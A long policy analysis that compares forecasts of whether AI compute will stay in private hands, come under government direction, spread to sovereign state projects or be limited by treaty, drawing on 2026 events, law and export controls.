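The federal research figure is from Schneier and Sanders, and the last two are estimates by Axios and Epoch AI. An Apollo-sized project would cost more than all federal research and development, but only about a third of what the hyperscalers are spending. The government could afford it, since Congress spent more than ten times that share of GDP in response to Covid. But if companies kept investing at their present rate, the state would be one large buyer among several. If the world's stock of compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 135 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, and 17 million would be roughly an eighth of that.

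The US government also has little compute to start from. Berg and Ho note that the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, has repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project. Epoch AI's ownership data don't list the department's AI systems separately, but they do set an upper limit on their size. At the end of 2025, all buyers outside China other than the hyperscalers, SpaceX and CoreWeave owned about 17% of the world's compute, or 3.4 million H100-equivalents. Even if the department had owned all 3.4 million, it would have had only an eighth of the 27 million in Berg and Ho's larger estimate.

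Electricity could be harder to obtain than money. Berg and Ho estimated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and thought that the 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity already planned for 2027 could supply it. Their estimate looks low, partly because they assumed 40% utilization. Dean expected data centers to need about 550 watts per H100-equivalent in 2027, or about 15 gigawatts for 27 million of them. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, data centers of that size would cost about $570 billion, still less than three years of Apollo-level spending, but the planned gas plants would supply little more than half the power. Judging by past projects, a power plant of more than 3 gigawatts takes about five years to build, though Berg and Ho expect government backing to shorten this considerably.

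### Taking compute instead of building it

A government that can use the companies' data centers doesn't have to build its own. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American compute would give a national project four to five times as much as the largest private project and bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year. The five leading developers used between 38 and 51% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so the merger Aschenbrenner predicted could put close to half of it under one project without adding any chips.

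The obvious legal tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, whose priority powers were in force in June 2025, according to testimony from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2025). Schadlow explains in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* that the president can require businesses to accept government defense contracts and fulfill them before other work, and can allocate scarce materials. If those powers extend to computing time, a president could put a government training run ahead of the work of a cloud company's other customers. Because the government would pay for the run, it would avoid the dispute over compensation that a seizure would cause.

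The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but that power lapsed on June 30, 1953, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mission Critical*. Ackerman's proposal to use the act to confiscate AI companies would therefore need another legal basis or a new law, as would the White House plan in *AI 2027* to take data centers from OpenBrain's competitors. The same is true of requisitioning power supplies, which Berg and Ho assume the act allows. Congress might pass such a law quickly in a war, but in peacetime a priority contract would be much easier to obtain. Under such a contract, Google or Microsoft would still own the chips, and the government would decide which work ran on them first.

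## The view that companies will own the compute and governments will direct it

A government has little need to buy Google's chips if it can get priority use of them. In 2024 the AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke used similar reasoning to forecast what they called soft nationalization. They expected the US government to gain control over the leading AI developers gradually, through rules, contracts and pressure, and to turn to full ownership only as a last resort. They thought Aschenbrenner's single government project was one of many possibilities, and not the most likely one.

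Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen sets of policy levers, most of which range from ordinary regulation to something close to a takeover:

| What the lever affects | Mild version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Permanent government liaisons inside the company | Government approval or appointment of executives |
| Training | Reports on large training runs | A ban on runs above a threshold |
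| Customers | Identity checks | A government agency as the only distributor |
| Compute | A register of chips | Government ownership of major clusters |
| Staff | Security clearances | Compulsory government employment |
| Shares | A minority stake | Purchase of the whole company |

They expected officials to choose whatever combination of levers dealt with the security problem at hand and was legally and politically feasible. In one scenario, set in 2029, US intelligence agencies learn that China is building swarms of autonomous combat drones. The government makes AI developers devote resources to military work, requires security clearances for key researchers, puts representatives on company boards and introduces permits for the newest chips. The companies still own their data centers at the end. Even in the most drastic scenario, the government buys only one company, a biotech startup.

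Cheng and Katzke thought a full takeover unlikely for several reasons. The industry had over $1 trillion in private funding, and some of the leading developers were closely integrated into very large corporations. They also expected officials to worry that nationalization might make the country lose its lead, when milder measures could meet most of their security concerns. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but told an audience in March 2026 that this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism.

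If the forecast is right, the number of private operators will barely change while authority over them moves to the state. The forecast's list of government controls covers almost anything a government does to an AI company, including signing a contract with it, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong. A stricter test is whether officials gain a say over when a training run starts or a model goes on sale. The US government used or threatened to use several of the listed controls in 2026, with varying success.

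### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. It did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", according to Lawfare. On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to agree. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to use the software anyway, or to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon apparently dropped the first threat and carried out the second.

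Hegseth based the designations on two procurement laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers whose products it considers a security risk. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On August 27 a federal judge in California set one aside because the law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about the use of AI.

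On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation even if Anthropic meant well, because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Agencies have mostly seen this law as protection against hostile or compromised suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that they may now be able to use it against any American company whose restrictions get in the way of government work.

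MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that 17 former national security officials support the request. They argue that the ruling would let any administration punish companies it dislikes. The government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

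This episode is weak evidence for soft nationalization. The Pentagon used a large customer's power to refuse a product and tell its contractors not to use it. Anthropic kept both restrictions and could still sell Claude to everyone else, including other parts of the federal government. Its annualized revenue more than tripled in the quarter when Hegseth designated the company a risk. The Pentagon gained no say over what Anthropic trains or releases to the public.

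### Control over releases

The government went further on June 2, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials with its ability to find software vulnerabilities, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, provides for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

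AI executives had already helped weaken the order. Trump had planned to sign a similar order with a 90-day review period on May 21, but called off the ceremony after Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks objected (Buntz, 2026, *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*).

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department showed that it could act without companies' voluntary cooperation. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two newest models. The rule also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had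 no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and export regulations let Commerce require a license for goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this use of the powers unprecedented. Commerce had never before treated access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give Commerce authority over remote access.

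The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials. Amazon supplies much of Anthropic's compute, so information from a compute owner led the state to shut down a customer's model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor and that, in its tests, several older and weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

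Commerce let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the letter, with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, notify officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and set aside a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The government gained the use of some private compute without buying or seizing any.

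Two White House offices next asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. The government cited no law, because it was only making a request. OpenAI agreed but objected to making this kind of process the long-term default. On June 26 it released the model to about 20 partners, with the government approving access "customer by customer", as Altman put it in a memo reported by Quartz (2026). The administration cleared a broad release on July 8.

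The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that together these steps amount to a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion before the GPT-5.6 restrictions ended. OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, which made the request hard to refuse, although it had already been discussing the release with officials by then. The government reportedly finished its framework in early August but kept it secret. It was still unpublished in October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers.

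The best evidence for Cheng and Katzke's forecast is that, in less than a month, two private companies held back their best models at the government's insistence, and no chips changed owners. But officials controlled only the release. Both companies had trained their models without asking permission, and Anthropic kept serving its older models from the same data centers.

### Stakes in the companies and a request to stop research

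Trump said in early June that his team would look into giving the American public a stake in AI companies. Buntz cites reports that senior officials had already held preliminary talks about buying shares. No government stake in OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have been announced by early December. Senator Bernie Sanders, who also wants to ban superintelligent AI, proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in stock, but Congress has not enacted it.

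Even owning half of OpenAI and Anthropic would give the state few chips, since both companies rent most of theirs. xAI owns large clusters, which Sanders's tax could move from "private" to "public/private" under Epoch AI's labels. If the shares carried votes, a half stake would also let the state block most of a company's decisions, while the 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly discussed would not.

In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, after the companies told the government about weaknesses their AI systems had found. The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep models from helping develop new attacks.

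Although its subject was narrow, this request matters for the forecast because it concerned research rather than the sale of a finished model. Cheng and Katzke had expected the US government to avoid holding back American AI research unless China agreed to similar limits. If the report is right, the NSA was willing to hold it back in at least one field. The companies' answer also suggests that they don't treat every government request as an order.

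### What the law allows

The Constitution makes it much cheaper for the federal government to direct compute than to own it. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The chips and servers that the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 would alone cost about $140 billion at the price Dean assumed for that year. The government usually owes nothing when it limits how owners use their property, unless a court finds the limit so severe that it amounts to a taking. A company would probably struggle to win compensation for a 19-day withdrawal.

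The president can't seize data centers without legal authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress hadn't given him any. The same principle limits licensing. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system for AI models unless an existing or new law authorized it.

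The day after Hegseth's threat, Rozenshtein (2026) concluded in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that what the act can compel depends on what the government demands. The act fits best when the government wants a product that a company already sells. It is less clear that officials could demand an existing model without the company's restrictions on use. Making a company train a new model that no longer refuses military tasks would be even harder to justify, because it isn't clear that the law covers products that don't yet exist, even when those products are masks and ventilators. The Pentagon dropped its threat, so no court had to settle these questions. Computing time is an easier case than a new model, because cloud companies already sell it.

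Speech protections could impose another limit. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether a model's weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The California ruling shows that the First Amendment can already protect developers when the government punishes them for their public statements.

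In practice, these limits may matter less than how slowly courts rule. A California court temporarily blocked one of the two designations against Anthropic within a month, but the other stayed in force. The first final ruling on either came only in August, when the 180 days for removing Claude were nearly over. The June 12 letter took effect the same evening. One of Anthropic's customers sued over it, but Commerce lifted the controls less than three weeks later, so the case may never produce a ruling on whether Commerce had the power to impose them. Because models lose their value quickly, a developer has good reason to negotiate with the government even when it expects to win in court.

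### Whether staff would stay

Courts can't make researchers work hard, or at all. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on several years as an engineer at a frontier developer to imagine how coercion could go wrong. The government first demands and gets an existing model, but within a year that model has fallen behind competitors'. The government then makes the company train a new version without the refusals it dislikes. The work takes twice as long as usual, and three or four senior researchers leave within a month. Investors begin to worry about political risk just as the company's enormous compute bills fall due. The government has to rescue the company and ends up controlling a developer that is no longer at the frontier.

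Many of the best researchers are already rich and can move to a competitor at will, since California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. According to jhallard, Meta's enormous pay packages did not help it catch back up with the leading American developers. If that's right, a state that took over a company's data centers but lost a few dozen key people might have acquired the less important part of the company.

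So far the milder forms of coercion have not started this spiral. Anthropic released stronger models after the designation, and its record share sale in November suggests that investors weren't scared off. But the Pentagon never made Anthropic retrain Claude, the step that drives people out in jhallard's story. The evidence from 2026 suggests that a government can delay a release without wrecking the developer, but nobody has tried anything harsher.

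### The dispute over public stakes

Adam Thierer makes a broader case against government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalization and the "soft" kind, which he defines more narrowly than Cheng and Katzke do, as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that competition reveals which products work because many companies can try, fail and replace each other. Once the government is a part-owner, he argues, officials have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue, and they will tend to protect the companies they have already chosen. Thierer would rather address AI's risks through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

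Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a limited public stake could make AI companies more accountable, and that citizens should get a share of the returns because these companies already benefit from public energy projects, defense contracts and access to chips. Kalash also warns that a state that profits from a company may be less willing to investigate it. To prevent this, an independent fund would hold the shares, with few or no voting rights, and the company would get no bailout, no preference in government purchasing and no exemption from competition or liability law.

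Thierer's and Kalash's positions are closer than they look, because Thierer objects mainly to officials steering companies and Kalash's safeguards are meant to prevent that. But a stake with no votes or influence would do little for accountability. It would give the public money, but regulators and courts would still have to hold companies to account. The conflict of interest also makes equity an awkward part of soft nationalization. Commerce might have hesitated to take Fable 5 off the market if the Treasury had owned 10% of Anthropic.

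### Licensing and the number of operators

Licensing might reduce the number of private operators if only large companies could afford to comply. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5, and it spent thousands of hours working with the US and British governments and other outside testers. A startup with fifty employees couldn't do the same. A secret threshold also puts small companies at a disadvantage, because they can't tell whether their next model will need review, whereas large developers can ask. Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick two days before the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), and a few phone calls from well-connected people were enough to stop the May order.

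But size didn't protect Anthropic, one of the largest developers, from the harshest treatment any developer received in 2026. The system might therefore favor companies on good terms with the administration, rather than large companies as such. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing that of a competitor, perhaps a company in which the president's family had invested. Small developers might even gain at first, since the June order is meant for the most capable models, which most small developers don't make.

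The effect on compute would depend on what the government licenses. If it refused to let Anthropic release any more models, Amazon, Google and SpaceX would still own the chips that Anthropic rents, and other developers would want them. The compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 was equal to 24% of the combined compute of the other four leading developers.

Permits for the chips themselves, also on Cheng and Katzke's list, would be more likely to reduce the number of owners. The smaller owners outside China had only about 17% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but they probably include most private operators. If many of them failed to get permits and sold their chips to larger companies, the number of operators could fall sharply while the private share of compute hardly changed.

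Domestic rules also cannot easily close a gap in American licensing, because Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models and anyone with enough chips can download and run them. These models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many different models, in mid-2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The US government's own evaluators judged one of them comparable to an American model about six months older. Strict licensing of American models would give customers a reason to switch to the Chinese ones, which small cloud companies could serve without training anything. The government would then have firm control over a few frontier developers but very little over the growing number of companies running models some months behind theirs.

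## The view that many governments will run their own compute

Nearly all the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so most other governments have no leading developer to regulate or take over. A government that wants control over the AI its country uses has to build compute or pay someone else to build it. Some forecasters expect dozens of governments to do this for fear of depending on the United States or China.

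Negele, Juijn and colleagues make the European case in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025). Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI compute, and its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Recent disputes with Washington over trade, security and technology have shown how much Europe relies on American military guarantees, energy and digital infrastructure. They conclude that the EU, on its present course, may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic decline.

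The fear became more concrete in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its two newest models because the Commerce Department required a license for foreign users. A foreign ministry that relied on either model would have lost access to it the same evening.

### The Sovereign AI Index

The fullest count of government projects is the Sovereign AI Index, kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. To qualify, a project needs a government's backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests and "material public investment" in domestic compute, models or data. The index had one project in January 2023. By mid-2026 it had 184 in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Governments launched 41 of them in the first half of 2026, after a record 51 in the previous six months.

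There are fewer state compute operators than projects. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* classes 59% of projects, or about 109, as infrastructure, but some of these only give researchers computing time, and others are data centers that haven't opened yet. Governments are turning toward compute, however. Infrastructure made up 80% of new projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62% in the previous six months.

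Most countries are doing very little. Forty percent of those in the index have a single project, and India has the most, with 11. Regional governments have also started launching projects. Bavaria, Sarawak in Malaysia, Ulsan in South Korea and the Indian states of Tamil Nadu and Odisha launched a total of six in the first half of 2026, as many as all regional governments had launched in the previous three years. If this continues, public operators could eventually outnumber countries.

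The money is much more concentrated than the projects. Ten countries account for about 90% of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Elsewhere, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, $300 million pays for about 8 megawatts of data center. By comparison, OpenAI was using 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025. CNAS warns that its totals for disclosed investment combine early announcements with signed contracts and money already spent.

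### State-backed clusters by region

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, counts machines instead of projects. Using Epoch AI's data, it gives the number of public or public-private AI supercomputers in each region by 2025:

| Region | Clusters |
|---|---|
| China | 85 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 44 |
| North America | 41 |
| East Asia and the Pacific, without China | 27 |
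| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 3 |
| South Asia | 2 |

The 44 in Europe and Central Asia are clusters, though some press reports have described them as countries. One country can have several. The region had only three clusters in 2018, and much of the growth came from EuroHPC, a program through which the EU and European governments buy supercomputers together.

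The regional figures add up to 210 clusters, of which 84 are outside China and North America. Not all of the 84 have a state operator, because the total includes private projects that a government only helped pay for. The counts are also cumulative, so a cluster that was large in 2019 may still count even if it is tiny by today's standards.

The Middle East has only three clusters in this table, although the UAE is one of the two largest investors in the CNAS index. This is partly because Stanford HAI leaves out planned systems, and the largest Gulf projects were still planned or under construction in 2025. Neither the number of clusters nor the amount of money announced is a good guide to how much compute a government has.

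### How large the clusters are

The next table compares four government-backed systems with OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, counting each Nvidia Blackwell chip as roughly 2.5 H100s.

| System | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, December 2025 | about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 | about 250,000 |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | about 24,000 |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell | about 10,000 |
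| Cluster used for South Korea's A.X K1 model | up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 | about 1,500 |
| Adastra2, France | 112 AMD MI300A | about 110 |

In December 2025, Abilene had about ten times the computing power of JUPITER, one of Europe's most powerful public machines. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy find in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than the site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. They put the EU's share of the world's high-performance AI compute below 5%, including data centers that American companies own in Europe. That would be less than 1 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when Anthropic had the use of about 1.2 million.

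A.X K1 shows what a small cluster can do. SK Telecom, a private company, led the consortium that trained the model from scratch in about 73 days, with government grants but on chips it bought itself. The model has 519 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), uses 33 billion of them for each token (a piece of text), and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Training took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. The largest training run known in mid-2025 used about 200 times as much compute.

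A government can get good use out of a model far behind the frontier. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model trained from scratch in Switzerland, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translates them better than a model from Meta. CNAS finds that about 40% of sovereign model projects now start from scratch because countries worry that foreign suppliers could cut them off. Demand for such models may well multiply the number of small state operators, but very few governments are trying to train a frontier model.

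### Programs in Europe, the Gulf and India

Europe has some of the clearest cases of state operation. Spain's science ministry, EuroHPC and the Galician government are paying for a $97 million AI supercomputer in Galicia for health research. The Galician government and Spain's national research council own the supercomputing center that will run it, so the state will both own and operate the machine.

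The EU's larger plan is to build up to five "gigafactories" for training advanced models, with €20 billion available. At Epoch AI's price, that sum alone would pay for about 0.6 gigawatts, a third of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. In June 2025, the month Abilene received its first chips, the European Commission received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest. A year later, Abilene had long been running, but the Commission had still not issued its formal call for proposals and nobody had started building.

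Slow construction is a problem across much of Europe. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center typically takes 42 months to go from approval to operation in Germany, 24 in the United States and 22 in the UAE. If the record for the largest AI data center keeps doubling every seven months, a German site designed to match today's record would open when the record was 64 times higher, and an Emirati one when it was about nine times higher.

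The Gulf states are the strongest candidates to become large state operators because they have money and can move quickly. In 2025, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up a company called HUMAIN to build AI infrastructure with partners such as Amazon and Nvidia, and the announced investment is $23 billion. The main threat is war, and Iran's military has publicly threatened AI infrastructure in the region, including OpenAI's planned data center in the UAE. In a financial model of ten countries by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the UAE ranks first for returns on a new data center but falls to sixth in a prolonged war. A government that wants compute for its own security might accept poor returns, but it would still have to protect the data center.

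India added four infrastructure programs in the first half of 2026, including one of the country's largest AI clusters, after hosting an international AI summit in February. Construction in India can be very slow; the American company Colt, for example, took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100-megawatt data center there. If Indian projects took a year less, the country would rise from fifth to second in the same model.

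Phillips-Robins and colleagues want more compute in democracies, but they advise governments to speed up permits and grid connections rather than spend scarce public money on a lucrative industry. If governments follow this advice, more countries will have large data centers, but companies will own most of them.

### Nvidia's sales and Deloitte's forecast

Nvidia's sales figures are the best evidence that the sovereign share is growing. In August 2025 the company expected to sell $20 billion of AI chips for sovereign projects that year, twice as much as the year before. According to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*, its sovereign AI revenue more than tripled in the quarter to October 2026 (presumably compared with a year earlier). Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) that revenue from all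 data center customers rose 110% over the year to $107.6 billion.

These figures allow a rough estimate of sovereign sales in the latest quarter. Data center revenue was about $51 billion a year earlier. If sovereign projects made up 15% of that, their average share for 2025, they brought in about $7.7 billion. Three times that is about $23 billion, or 21% of the latest quarter's data center revenue. But governments bought only some of these chips, since corporations generally own the projects that Nvidia calls sovereign. Hyperscalers spent $60.1 billion in the same quarter.

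The consultancy Deloitte predicts that companies outside the United States and China will double their share of the world's AI compute from 10% to 20% by 2030. It also expects governments and companies to commit over $100 billion to sovereign compute in 2026. The 2030 forecast is based on the nationality of the companies that manage the compute and doesn't give a figure for state ownership. If a private Dutch cloud company took customers from Microsoft, the share would rise without any government involvement. Amazon's €8 billion "European Sovereign Cloud" in Germany wouldn't add to the share, because Amazon is American.

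If the world's compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 46 times larger after four years. Operators outside the two countries would then need about 91 times as much compute as they started with to double their share.

### Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud

The word "sovereign" fits the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud well. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement sponsors it, and CNAS lists the department as its owner. The cloud is meant to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate and help Abu Dhabi's government become what Oracle calls the world's first "fully AI-native government" by 2027.

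Oracle, not the Abu Dhabi government, runs the cloud on its own platform, using Nvidia chips and infrastructure from the Emirati company G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Deloitte, which forecasts growth in this kind of project, is paid to implement this one. The cluster would be classed as state compute if sorted by sponsor or owner, but as private American compute if sorted by operator. Abu Dhabi can decide what its departments run there, but it depends on Oracle to keep the service running.

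The project also shows why announced investment is a poor measure of compute. CNAS gives the project's budget as $3.54 billion and lists 4,000 chips. At Abilene's ratio of about 2 kilowatts per chip, those chips need 8 megawatts of capacity, which would cost about $300 million at Epoch AI's price. The budget is almost 12 times that, so most of it must be for software and services or for chips that CNAS doesn't list.

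### Which governments can buy the chips

A state that owns and runs a data center still needs chips. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine a sovereign compute project outside China that uses no American technology. Chinese chips aren't an easy alternative, because the US government warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips risks violating American export rules. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes the warning. US officials therefore have a lot of influence over which governments can become large operators.

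The Biden administration tried to use this influence worldwide. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it published the Framework for AI Diffusion, or diffusion rule. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) explains that exporters would have needed a license to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country. Eighteen close allies would have received chips with few restrictions. For most other countries, the rule limited how many chips approved data center operators could install, so a government that could afford a large cluster might still not have been allowed to build it.

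The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to start, that it would not enforce them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The repeal also ended the rule's controls on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

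Export controls now depend on the destination and the customer. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters already needed licenses to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, including China and most of the Middle East. On November 19, 2026, the bureau added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Western European governments generally don't need licenses, so money and slow construction limit them more than export rules do.

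In the five added countries, the rule favors American companies over local governments. Microsoft can send chips to its own data center in Malaysia without a license if it files the required reports, but a Malaysian ministry needs a license to buy the same chips. This could raise the private American share of compute in countries that are trying to depend less on American companies.

The UAE got better terms in July, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can receive advanced chips without a license, but government-owned corporations can do so only if the bureau approves them. An Emirati ministry that builds its own cluster therefore has an easier path than an Emirati state company similar to Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN would have.

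The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every user of the chips have approval. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists Oracle, G42 and Core42 among the approved companies, so the main parties to Abu Dhabi's cloud qualify for now. G42 and Core42 will have to reapply if they haven't become American companies by April 6, 2027. The US government can influence who runs compute in the UAE, and even the nationality of the companies involved.

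American control can also continue after the chips arrive. The November rule's license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies can apply to chips already installed abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A government that rented its cluster's spare capacity to a Chinese company could therefore need a U.S. license to keep that customer.

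## The view that bans or treaties will leave few permitted operators

Some researchers and lawmakers want to go much further than export rules by banning frontier training, either for everyone or for all but a single approved project. They worry mainly about superintelligence, AI so much more capable than people that its makers might lose control of it. The few remaining operators would answer to governments or an international body.

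Most people who describe this outcome recommend it rather than predict it. The most detailed plan is a draft treaty by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet. They believe that leaders would act if they understood the danger, but they don't estimate how likely that is or how likely governments are to adopt a treaty.

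### The MIRI draft agreement

The United States and China would lead the coalition. At first they would be the only members of its executive council, which decides by consensus, and a technical body under the council would coordinate inspections. The draft limits both training runs and clusters:

| Size | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
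| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Illegal, apart from approved exceptions |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 FLOP | Illegal, apart from approved exceptions |
| Cluster of up to 16 H100-equivalents | Can stay undeclared |
| Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Government must declare it and place it in a monitored site |

These limits are very low. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the training limit is about a third of the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce such agreements, lists looser proposals that would ban training only above 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

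Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared site, but they wouldn't have to take ownership. Companies could keep large data centers where they are, under monitoring, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely. Armies and intelligence agencies could also keep their data centers, possibly with fewer foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring than companies would have. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips from its members.

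### A company with 10,000 chips and a university with 50

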